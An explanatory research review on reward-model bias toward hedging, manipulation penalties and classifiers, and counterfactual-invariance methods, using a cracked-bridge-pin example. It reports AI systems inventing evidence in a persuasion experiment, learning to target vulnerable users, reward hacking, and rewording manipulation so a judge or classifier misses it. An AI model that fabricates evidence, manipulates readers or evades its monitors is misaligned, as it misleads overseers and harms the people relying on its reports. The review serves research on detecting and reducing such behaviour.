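The effect is easiest to see in a model whose last step is a weighted sum, r = w·h. The correction changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p), where p is the hedging direction and α is the strength of the correction. If a text has a hedging component (p·h) of 3 and the model's weight on that direction (w·p) is −2, hedging lowers the score by 6 points, and full correction (α = 1) restores them. Full correction also removes anything else the model represents along that direction.

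The table shows that the correction nearly eliminated the accuracy lost to hedging. It also made the models' preferences depend more on whether they could answer the question. After the correction, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 59% to 74% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly, and in 23% to 51% when it had not. But 59% to 74% is too low, because a correct answer without a needless hedge should win nearly every time, as it did before the correction.

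Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, was 70.1% both before and after the correction. The correction changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases on that test. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain, at 3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the answers preferred before. The direction had come from a single phrase, so these ratings are some evidence that it captures hedging more generally.

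The method has limits. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it could answer the question. Full correction for confidence raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B, where the direction apparently held useful information. A similar correction for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without other losses, such as less agreement with right ones. They did not train a language model on the scores corrected for hedging, so the effect on its writing is unknown.

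### LLM judges and hedges

Some developers use an LLM judge where others use a reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges, all now superseded, on answers to factual questions. Each judge saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the answer being judged matched the reference. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

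| Judge | Plain | With certainty marker | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Every judge except GPT-4-turbo ranked the three styles in the same order as OpenAssistant's reward model, with plain statements first and hedges last. GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the hedged answers even though it was given the reference answer. Hedging had less effect when GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, where hedging the right one lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%.

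The bias can also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B, as judge, chose a stronger model's output over a weaker model's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's output lowered that to 22.8%.

People given the same question-answering task showed almost no bias. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with certainty markers and 87.0% for answers with hedges. The tasks may explain why this differs from the finding about annotators. These people had a reference answer and judged only correctness, whereas preference raters choose the better answer overall and often have nothing to check it against. Without a reference, a hedge may be the best clue they have that something is wrong.

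### Rewards that pay for calibration

A model can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. Because both copies include a score, this comparison shows a preference for high confidence over low, but not how either compares with an answer that has no score.

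One of their remedies is to retrain the reward model on altered pairs. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and then computes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model claims 90% confidence, and an answer 1 below average loses 0.8 for the same claim. Both remedies gave lower calibration error than ordinary training, with similar or better accuracy. The formula uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, however, so a wrong answer that impresses the reward model still earns a bonus for confidence.

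Where an answer key exists, a developer can reward calibration directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several schemes for doing this on small models, using data that included mathematics problems. Schemes based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models, while schemes designed to tolerate overconfidence produced overconfident ones. The standard Brier score penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

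The system that estimates a 10% chance that the pin is cracked through has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 if it reports 10%, and about 0.88 if it reports 99%. Honest reporting minimises the expected penalty. But to calculate the penalty, the developer has to find out afterwards whether the pin was cracked, which ordinary preference data do not record.

### Emotion, urgency and imagery

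The findings so far concern confidence, and they do not carry over to the rest of forceful style.

The closest evidence on emotion words comes from Christian and colleagues, who had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher than negative ones, but negative words scored higher when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever. The models evidently reward emotion that suits the question, rather than always favouring positive or negative words. Because the replies were single words, these results don't show whether adding "appalling" to a warning would raise or lower its score.

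None of these studies varied urgency. Raters might reward a deadline because it makes advice easier to act on, or mark it down because they dislike pressure. Researchers could test this with the design that Fein and colleagues used for hedges, scoring a sound recommendation with and without "tonight" and then doing the same for an unsound one.

None of them varied concrete imagery either. Christian and colleagues found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones, so an unusual image might score lower. But a phrase can be both common and vivid, as "school bus" is.

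### Adding a manipulation penalty

A system could report a cracked pin in three ways: "There is no doubt that the pin is cracked through", "The pin is cracked through", or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the pin is cracked through". A reward model like OpenAssistant's would probably score the plain statement highest and the hedged one lowest. If a manipulation classifier relies on certainty markers and flags only the first version, both signals favour the plain statement over the first, and the trained model should settle on the plain statement.

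If the classifier also gives hedged text a lower manipulation score than plain text, the plain statement gets a higher reward but a larger penalty. Which version scores higher overall then depends on whether the difference in penalty is larger than the difference in reward. Reward models have no known general preference for emotion words that would offset a penalty on them, and whether they favour or disfavour urgency and imagery is unknown.

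Dropping the certainty marker may not make the reader any less certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people saw only the opening words of an answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with certainty markers. A bridge system with one reading from an unreliable sensor could therefore avoid the penalty on certainty markers by writing "The pin is cracked through", and the overseer would be just as misled.

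Lamparth and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this combination, though they penalised length. They trained a small Llama model on scores from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the reward models that strongly disfavoured hedges. Without a length penalty, the trained model's stated confidence did not change, so a bias in the reward does not always show up in the trained model. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

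Hedges add words, so penalising length discourages them, and the reward model does not penalise their absence. A penalty on one feature of style can change another that the developer was not measuring. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own output, because tests of the reward model on a fixed set of texts cannot reveal such a shift.

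## Whether a manipulation penalty pushes models toward hedged, flat prose

The main worry about a manipulation penalty is that a model trained with one will stop writing forcefully even when the facts call for it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The penalty responds to style, so a forceful text costs more than a calm text with the same claims.
2. Style is easier to change than substance.
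3. No other reward outweighs the penalty.

If all three premises hold, training removes forceful wording from both sound and manipulative texts, and some of the manipulation remains in calmer wording. The second premise matters only for manipulative texts. A sound text has no manipulation to remove, so a model can reduce its penalty only by toning down the wording, and the first and third premises are enough to predict that it will.

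No published experiment appears to have trained a model with a manipulation penalty and measured how forceful its honest writing was before and after. The closest study penalised manipulative strategies but did not measure style. The other evidence comes from related tasks, such as counselling replies, image captions and financial guidance.

### What each change saves

Suppose the developer sets

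reward = task score − λ × flag probability,

where λ is the size of the penalty and the flag probability is the classifier's score for the text. The example classifier whose training data tied forceful style to the manipulation label gave four scores: 90% for a forceful text with a fault in its content, 63% for a forceful text without one, 37% for a calm text with a fault and 10% for a calm text without one.

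| Change | Flag probability | Penalty saved |
|---|---|---|
| Calm a manipulative text, keep the fault | 90% to 37% | 0.53λ |
| Mend the fault, keep the tone | 90% to 63% | 0.27λ |
| Calm the text and mend the fault | 90% to 10% | 0.80λ |
| Calm a sound text | 63% to 10% | 0.53λ |

A change is worth making only if it reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the task score. Let f be the task score lost when the model calms a text, and m the task score lost when it fixes the fault. Calming reduces the penalty by 0.53λ whether or not the model also fixes the fault, so the model calms the text whenever f is less than 0.53λ. Likewise, it fixes the fault whenever m is less than 0.27λ.

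With λ = 1, f = 0.3 and m = 0.4, the model tones down the language but leaves the manipulation in. In the bridge example, it turns the faked alarm into a faked memo that still reports a crack the system has identified as cosmetic. It also turns the honest alarm into the honest memo, because toning it down lowers the reward by 0.3 but lowers the penalty by 0.53.

A larger penalty would remove the fault too, once λ exceeds 0.4/0.27, or about 1.5. At that setting, the model also tones down every text whose forceful wording is worth less than about 0.79 (0.53 × 1.48) to the task. A penalty just strong enough to remove the fault therefore also removes forceful wording worth up to about twice as much as the fault.

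The outcome is better if the task score does not reward manipulation. If the airline model described earlier were not rewarded for selling vouchers, m would be close to zero, and even a small penalty would remove the manipulation. The model would still tone down its non-manipulative texts, because that depends only on f.

These figures assume a penalty proportional to the classifier's score. A developer might instead subtract the full λ whenever the score passes 50%. Making either kind of forceful text calmer would then avoid the whole penalty, while fixing the fault would not reduce it, because a score of 63% is still above the threshold.

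### What the penalty responds to

The first premise depends on the classifier. If the content check in the earlier example were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the four scores would be about 97%, 31%, 69% and 3%. Fixing a fault would then reduce the penalty by about two-thirds of λ, and calming the text would reduce it by only 0.28λ. As long as the penalty follows the score, the model still has a reason to tone down an honest alarm, even one the classifier correctly passes. A 50% threshold removes that reason, because the honest alarm scores only 31% and incurs no penalty. A threshold can therefore prevent flattening when the classifier is good, though it makes flattening worse when the classifier is poor.

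The direction of the change also depends on what the penalty targets. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used nearly the same formula for a different purpose. They trained one model to write a counsellor's replies and another to write short stories, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward model's score for each fault an LLM judge found. During training, a separate language model wrote the list of faults by looking for recurring faults in answers the reward model scored highly.

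Several of the listed faults were forms of hedging. One was introducing an observation with a disclaimer such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark", which the description says makes a reply "feel less direct and confident". Others were closer to forceful style, including inflated praise in counselling replies and stories whose stakes grow to a cosmic scale.

The penalties removed many surface habits. Without them, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The habit spread the same way at first in training with penalties, until a penalty for it took effect. By the end of that training, replies averaged fewer than two of the listed faults, compared with more than four without penalties.

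The penalised model's writing also scored higher on an outside measure, the MindEval benchmark of mental health support conversations. It finished at 3.84, while the unpenalised model peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The gap was largest on the rating for whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, where the penalised model scored 3.66 and the unpenalised model scored 2.52.

These results show that a penalty on wording can make prose more direct and less formulaic. But a good counsellor's reply can do without "Okay" and a needless disclaimer. The study did not test a penalty on wording that a text may need, such as urgent language in an honest warning.

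### Why tone may change first

The second premise is easier to assess with the training method in view. Baldo and colleagues used a common one, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

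Suppose the bridge system writes 16 honest reports about the cracked pin, 12 forceful and four calm, with equal task scores. With λ = 1, the average penalty is (12 × 0.63 + 4 × 0.10)/16, or about 0.50. Each calm report has an advantage of about +0.40 and each forceful report about −0.13, so the next reports will tend to be calmer. If all 16 had been forceful and scored 0.63, every advantage would have been zero and the penalty would have had no effect on the model.

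The method can therefore favour a change only if some of the sampled answers already contain it. A model's wording usually varies between samples, but a false claim may appear in all 16, particularly if the model does not recognise that it is false. The tone can then change quickly while the claim stays. If a model always wrote in the same tone but made the false claim only some of the time, the claim would change first.

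### When a reward for confidence reverses the result

The third premise fails if something else in the reward pays enough for forceful wording. Suppose the reward model gives the forceful version of a text b points more than the calm version, in addition to any difference f in task score. Calming then pays only if

f + b < 0.53λ.

With λ = 1 and f = 0.1, the result reverses when b exceeds 0.43. Above that, the model keeps its forceful tone in both sound and manipulative texts, and the penalty improves a manipulative text only if fixing the fault lowers the reward by less than 0.27. A developer could raise λ to restore the pressure on tone, or lower it to protect forceful wording, but either change would also alter the pressure on substance.

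Reward models do not clearly supply such a bonus. They tend to score hedged text lower, but the one tested on certainty markers also scored plain statements above emphatic ones. The lower scores for hedged text weaken the penalised model's incentive to hedge. Suppose a plain memo has a 10% chance of being flagged and a hedged one 5%. Hedging then reduces the penalty by 0.05λ, so with λ = 1 it lowers the total reward if the reward model deducts more than 0.05 for it. Under a typical reward model, the argument therefore predicts flat prose more strongly than hedged prose.

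In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the penalised models gave up some of their reward-model score to avoid penalties. They ended with 0.92 against the unpenalised models' 1.00 in counselling, and 10.93 against 12.19 in story writing.

Models are more likely to hedge when the reward penalizes mistakes but gives little credit for being specific. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports an example from image captioning, in which a language model judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Training on that score quickly reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of what the pictures showed. The model had apparently learned that cautious captions were safer than detailed ones. A manipulation penalty could have a similar effect if the classifier rarely flags short, vague text.

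The researchers' own training method treats a hedge as an error when the image is clear. It also reduces the reward for captions that often use phrases such as "possibly" or "might be":

new reward = reward × e^(−c × max(0, n − q)),

where n is the number of such phrases, q is a free allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the strength. If c were 0.1 and the allowance two, a caption with five hedges would keep about 74% of its reward. The allowance leaves room for some honest doubt, but this part of the formula only counts phrases. A caption for a blurred photograph could need more hedges than the allowance permits.

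### The persuasion experiment

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to persuade and then penalised manipulative methods. The main task uses records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London from 1674 to 1913. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor. It gets a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to convince a juror, played by the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that the defendant is guilty. In the main comparison, the juror is stubborn and initially puts the probability of guilt at 10%.

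The researchers first rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, with a small extra reward for correct formatting. Over training, the average rise grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The number of invented evidence claims also grew, from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the 4B model cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in the evidence.

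They then added a penalty. An LLM judge, the same model that played the juror, checked each game for 11 strategies that the researchers class as misaligned. Four of these are distortive, such as false information and misrepresentation, and seven are coercive, such as threats and dictating what the juror should believe. The reward became

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used.

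The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 90 percentage points, so the penalty for three misaligned strategies cancels the largest possible gain. A single strategy is worth using only if it adds more than 30 percentage points to the juror's final belief.

Over 200 training steps with the penalty, the number of misaligned strategies per game fell by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies. Persuasion improved by 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% without a penalty and with a prompt that gave no guidance on strategies.

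Much of the coercion in these games consists of phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief" or statements that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. A prosecutor can delete these and still present the same case, but deleting an invented confession weakens the case. The penalty most reduced the kind of manipulation that is easier to remove, as the second premise of the argument about style and substance predicts.

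The experiment by Wei and colleagues does not test the argument, because they did not measure emotion words, certainty markers, urgency or imagery. Their rules also exempted most forceful style. The 31 permitted strategies include appeals to guilt, fear and anger, emotional stories, and time pressure. Under the judge's instructions, general claims of certainty, such as "guilt is beyond any doubt", did not count as misrepresentation. If the judge followed its instructions, it penalized the prosecutor very little for forceful wording, and the argument's first premise was mostly false in this experiment.

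One published transcript is consistent with that. It covers the same theft case and comes from a 4B model trained with the penalty after learning from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. The invented confession and video no longer appear in the two rounds shown, but the prosecutor still calls the defendants' explanations "highly incriminating" and one of their denials "a deliberate falsehood". The juror's belief reaches 82% after the second round. This prose is neither hedged nor flat, but the researchers chose the example, and one transcript is not enough to establish what was typical.

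There are also other explanations for why distortion fell less than coercion:

- The penalty depends on whether a strategy appears at all. Six invented claims cost the same 0.3 as one, so a prosecutor that cuts five of them saves nothing.
- The models may not know that they are inventing evidence. When the researchers asked them whether their own invented claims were true, models from later in training accepted more of the claims, and they accepted more when asked in the middle of a trial. But extra training that made detection nearly perfect hardly changed the number of misaligned strategies when there was no penalty, so failure to recognise inventions cannot be the whole explanation.
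- Invented evidence is unusually effective in this game, because the juror's instructions say that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. This could also explain why persuasive gains shrank, without any loss of forceful wording.

The real reduction in manipulation may be smaller than measured, because the same judge both set the penalty and measured the result. A model can learn to avoid being flagged by that judge without becoming less manipulative. Doctoral students reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games, including some from penalised models, and agreed with 95% of them (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance). That is some reassurance, but seeing the judge's verdicts may have influenced the students, and 30 games are too few to rule out a modest amount of evasion.

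The experiment does provide some evidence about the third premise, because its task score directly rewarded persuasion and a penalty of 0.3 still changed how the models argued. Most assistants get no extra reward when a reader acts on their advice, so they would lose less by writing calmly. This makes the third premise more plausible for them than for the prosecutors in this experiment.

Researchers could use the same set-up to test the argument with little extra work. They could count each feature of forceful style in games from penalised and unpenalised models, separating trials with strong evidence from those with weak evidence. Forceful wording should fall in both groups if the penalty flattens prose in general, but mainly in the weak-evidence group if the penalty removes only unwarranted force.

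### Flat prose without a manipulation penalty

That test needs the unpenalised models because ordinary training may flatten prose too. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, continue short stories from The New Yorker and two other collections. The first version had only been trained to predict text. The other three came from successive stages of post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant. A classifier then assigned an emotion to each sentence.

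In the New Yorker continuations, the share of sentences expressing conflict fell from about 47% in the first version to 7.5% in the last, while the share of neutral sentences rose from about 13% to 45%. The original authors' endings had about 20% conflict and 29% neutral sentences, so the first version was more heated than the human writing and the last was flatter. Three other model families also expressed less conflict, surprise and curiosity after post-training. Sadness and warmth, however, stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training.

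The study by Li and colleagues is evidence only that post-training in general can narrow a model's emotional range. They studied fiction, which is very different from safety warnings, and did not identify the cause, study a manipulation penalty or ask readers whether the stories felt flat. A developer who finds that a penalised model writes flatly would therefore need to compare it with the same model trained for just as long without the penalty.

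### Warnings that understate danger

If a penalty does flatten honest warnings, it first harms readers who use tone to prioritize their reading. An overseer with 40 calmly worded memos to read may not reach the one about the cracked pin before the morning traffic starts.

Flat prose may also be shorter, and shorter answers can leave out warnings. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to give short, plain answers with few lists or headings. The median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Although the training did not cover financial advice, the share of required risk disclosures that a strict detector found in guidance about securities fell from 27.6% to 6.1%. These disclosures include the warning that investors may lose their principal.

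Most of the drop came from shorter answers. When Han instructed both the original and the restyled model to write answers of a set length, the gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to between 3 and 5 at 400 characters or more, and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. A later training stage aimed at disclosures raised the disclosure rate to about 94% while the answers stayed short, so short answers could still include the warnings. Han acknowledges that the two disclosure detectors agreed much less on some models' answers than on others', and that the records cannot confirm which model produced each set of disclosure answers. Because the study is about brevity, it is relevant to a manipulation penalty only if the penalty makes answers shorter or less complete.

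### Hedges that misstate confidence

A needless hedge does little harm if the right decision is the same with or without it. For example, "the pin may be cracked" is enough to justify closing a bridge that might collapse.

Hedging does harm when the overseer has to choose between warnings. Suppose there is one repair crew and two bridges. A clear scan gives a 95% chance that the first bridge has a cracked pin, and an unreliable sensor gives a 10% chance for the second. If the system reports that each pin "may be cracked", the overseer can only guess, and the crew reaches a cracked pin 52.5% of the time instead of 95%. Stating the probabilities would solve this without forceful wording, if the classifier does not treat a figure like 95% as overconfidence.

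### Calm manipulation that passes

A developer may use the same classifier for the penalty and to screen reports after training. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, half of them manipulative, the classifier flagged 400 manipulative texts and missed the 100 that were calm. If training makes every text calm but leaves the manipulative ones manipulative, all the scores fall to 37% or 10%, so the classifier flags nothing and misses all 500 manipulative texts.

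This would look like a complete success from the flag rate alone. A developer who suspected the problem could lower the threshold to 25%, which would flag the 350 manipulative texts in which the content check finds a fault, along with 150 sound ones. But the developer would see no reason in the scores to do this. To find the problem, people would have to check a sample of unflagged reports against the inspection records.

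*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives an early sign that training against a judge can change how models manipulate. Models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behave well with everyone else. Filtering out problematic outputs with LLM judges during training helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Subtler manipulation is not necessarily calmer in tone, and filtering differs from subtracting a penalty, but both methods favour manipulation that the judge misses.

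### Whether flat prose is a cheap price

The argument for a manipulation penalty is that flat prose does little harm compared with missed manipulation. A calm warning still contains the facts, most reports are routine and lose nothing by being calm, and a reader who isn't alarmed has more time to check. But a successful manipulation may lead to an irreversible decision.

The strength of this defence depends on what the penalty removes. Suppose 200 of a system's 10,000 reports are manipulative and 20 are honest emergency warnings. If the penalty halves the manipulation, it prevents 100 manipulative reports. If calm wording also makes the overseer overlook one in ten emergencies, two emergencies will be missed. The penalty then does more good than harm unless a missed emergency is more than 50 times as harmful as a manipulative report. That could be true of a bridge collapse if most of the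 manipulation concerns small matters, but in many other settings the penalty would still be worthwhile.

But if the penalty changes only the tone, it prevents none of the 200 manipulative reports and still causes the two misses. The risk of false negatives is then a reason against the penalty, because calmer manipulation is harder for the classifier to catch. A calmer tone might make a manipulative message less effective, but there is little evidence for this. In the DeepMind study, telling a model to use manipulative cues barely changed how many people ended with a markedly stronger belief.

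The defence therefore needs evidence from something other than the training classifier that manipulation itself fell. The persuasion experiment offers a partial example, since people can compare each claim with a fixed list of evidence. A bridge operator could similarly check a random sample of reports against the pins.

The operator could also reduce the harm from flat prose by adding a field to each report for the latest safe time to act. An entry of "before 6 a.m." would put the honest memo at the top of the overseer's list without emotional language. A dishonest system could enter the same time for a cosmetic crack, so someone would still have to inspect the pin.

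## Training methods that reduce reliance on style

Deadline fields and spot checks limit the harm that a style-sensitive classifier can do. Developers can also train the classifier to depend less on style. Its score should still respond to forceful wording in some way, and developers have to decide how.

### Ignoring style completely

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the obvious answer precisely. Let Z be a feature that should not affect a model's output, such as how forceful a text is. Let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

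f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A manipulation classifier that is invariant to forceful style gives an honest message the same score whether it is written as an alarm or as a memo. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition of invariance to reward models, with answer length as the feature. Developers can come close to invariance for a feature as simple as length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model for mathematics whose average score hardly changed between short and long answers.

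Forceful style differs from length because it can mislead. A report that calls a rattling handrail "an appalling danger" exaggerates the problem, but an invariant classifier has to treat it like a report that merely says the handrail rattles. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that an invariant model discards any parts of a text that depend on the feature and also bear on the correct label, even if they would help on every dataset. The model loses no useful information only when the link between feature and label is "purely spurious". They write that whether to treat a link as spurious is a judgement for the analyst, and for forceful style that judgement depends on the facts of each case.

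### Penalising only the excess

A better target compares the force a message expresses, e, with the force that the stakes and evidence warrant, w. A penalty on max(0, e − w) applies only to force above w, whereas a penalty on e applies to all forceful wording. In the table, e and w both range from 0 to 1.

| Message | e | w | Penalty on e | Penalty on excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest alarm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
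| Honest memo | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Faked alarm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Faked alarm, reworded as a memo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Faked all-clear | 0.1 | not known | 0.1 | 0.1 at most |

The penalty on e is the same for both alarms and gives an honest system a reason to write the memo instead. Penalizing excess distinguishes the two alarms, and the honest system gains nothing by toning its alarm down. But a dishonest system can cut its penalty from 0.8 to 0.2 by rewording the faked alarm, even though the cracked pin is still invented. The formula measures only exaggeration, so the developer needs another method for false claims and for omissions like the one in the faked all-clear.

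The value of w also has to come from a source outside the message, such as an inspection log or someone who has looked at the pin. If the system in training reports w, a dishonest system can report 0.9 for a cosmetic crack. An LLM judge that estimates w from the message alone would set it at 0.9 for both alarms, because both describe a through-crack, and the faked alarm would then have no excess.

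A judge may follow outside records even when they are wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had two open models review answers that cited clauses of documents, with and without a registry of which clauses were still in force. When the registry wrongly listed a current clause as replaced, false alarms on the nine correct answers rose from six without a registry to nine for Qwen2.5-14B, and from four to eight for Gemma. The nine answers cited only three clauses, so the result is a hypothesis for a larger test. In the bridge example, if a log wrongly listed the crack as cosmetic, w would be set at 0.1 and the honest alarm would lose 0.8.

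Small errors in the estimate of w also matter, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose the estimate for the real crack is 0.8 half the time and 1.0 the other half. An alarm with e = 0.9 then has an average penalty of 0.05, which the system can avoid by writing at 0.8, so it learns to write slightly below the warranted force. Subtracting a tolerance of 0.1 from the excess would remove this incentive but would also leave small exaggerations unpenalized.

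### What a style-blind classifier costs

Full invariance may still improve on a classifier that mostly reacts to style, and Veitch and colleagues show how to approximate it without rewriting any texts. The developer marks which training texts are forceful, then adds a term to the training loss that grows as the scores of forceful and calm texts differ more. One version of this term compares all forceful texts with all calm ones, and another compares them separately within each label. The within-label version is the right one if forceful wording accompanies the manipulation label only because a phrase search selected the texts.

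Using the wrong version can make the correction less effective or even counterproductive. In one experiment, researchers planted a meaningless marker in common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, so that the marker partly predicted the review's score. Changing the marker flipped as few as 1.4% of the model's verdicts with the within-label term, but at least 2.8% with the other version. In another test, on real reviews, the wrong version made models more sensitive to sentiment than they were without any correction.

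Models trained with the right version no longer used the shortcut, so they did somewhat worse on data like their training data and better on data where the shortcut's link to the label had changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 training texts, style alone classified 80% correctly and the content check alone 70%. A classifier that switched from style to content would miss 150 of the 500 manipulative texts instead of 100, but it would wrongly flag only 30% of the honest forceful texts instead of all of them. On new data in which half of each class was forceful, the old classifier's accuracy would fall to 50% and the new one's would stay at 70%. A developer who tested only on the original data would see only the drop from 80% to 70%.

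A text-only classifier that ignores style also has to score the honest memo the same way as the two alarms. If it passes the honest messages, it misses the faked alarm, which a crude classifier that flags all forceful texts would catch. It also has no basis for flagging the faked all-clear. This limit applies to every method below that gives the classifier only the message.

### Adding matched pairs to the training data

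Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of existing texts to the training data. A style pair has the same claims and the same label in different wording. A substance pair changes the labeled property while keeping the wording as similar as possible, so its two texts get different labels. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, made substance pairs automatically by replacing the words that determined a label with their antonyms and reversing the label. An ordinary classifier lost 10% to 37% of its accuracy on altered texts written by people. Training on the added pairs raised accuracy by 12% to 25% over that classifier.

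If the developer in the 1,000-text example rewrites each text in the opposite style and adds the new version with the same label, exactly half of each class will be forceful, so style will no longer predict the label.

Substance pairs are harder to make for manipulation. The honest and faked alarms are an ideal pair because their wording is identical, but a text-only classifier can't learn anything from one text with two contradictory labels. The pair becomes useful when the classifier also reads the inspection log, which records "through-crack" for the honest alarm and "cosmetic" for the faked one.

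Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used both kinds of training signal on reward models. A language model listed the qualities that mattered for an answer, such as factuality, and rewrote answers to be better or worse on one of them. The researchers also added pairs that the reward model had to treat as ties, using the loss

−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

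where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the first. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero. With one base model, Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on the general test RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%.

They avoided using simple paraphrases as ties in their main method, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Instead, they paired two existing answers with an unrelated question, so that both were useless and neither deserved a higher score. This would not work for manipulation, because a guilt trip is still manipulative when it answers the wrong question. A manipulation classifier needs examples whose style has actually been rewritten, and people with access to the facts have to check them.

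Anyone training on such pairs also has to decide which ones should get equal scores. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, where they studied mentions of race and gender in users' prompts. Such mentions should change a model's answer only sometimes. They sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts into three groups: "invariant" where the answers should match, "dependent" where the difference matters, and "agnostic" where either is acceptable. Labeling a pair "dependent" required citing the specific content that should differ. They then trained for consistency on the invariant pairs alone. This slowed the growth of bias during training but didn't prevent it, and in a mixed dataset it preserved the quality of answers to dependent prompts.

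For style, the alarm and the memo about a real crack would be an invariant pair, and the two reports about the handrail would be a dependent pair. Sorting pairs this way gives a rough value of w during labelling. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable norms, and labels for proportionate wording would too.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, show both what augmentation can achieve and how it can go too far. They tested reward models and LLM judges that compare answers for overall quality, and no manipulation classifiers. They looked for bias towards five features:

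- length
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy
- vagueness, meaning many unspecific claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it contained more of the feature, then rewrite that version to remove the feature. Because both texts in the resulting pair are machine rewrites, a model cannot prefer one merely for its traces of rewriting. Three people compared the texts in each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote.

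*Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the text with more of the feature, and *miscalibration* is the share in which its choice conflicts with the human majority. The four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, averaged 39.4% miscalibration. Miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure, because people liked lists nearly as much as the models did. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic text roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people.

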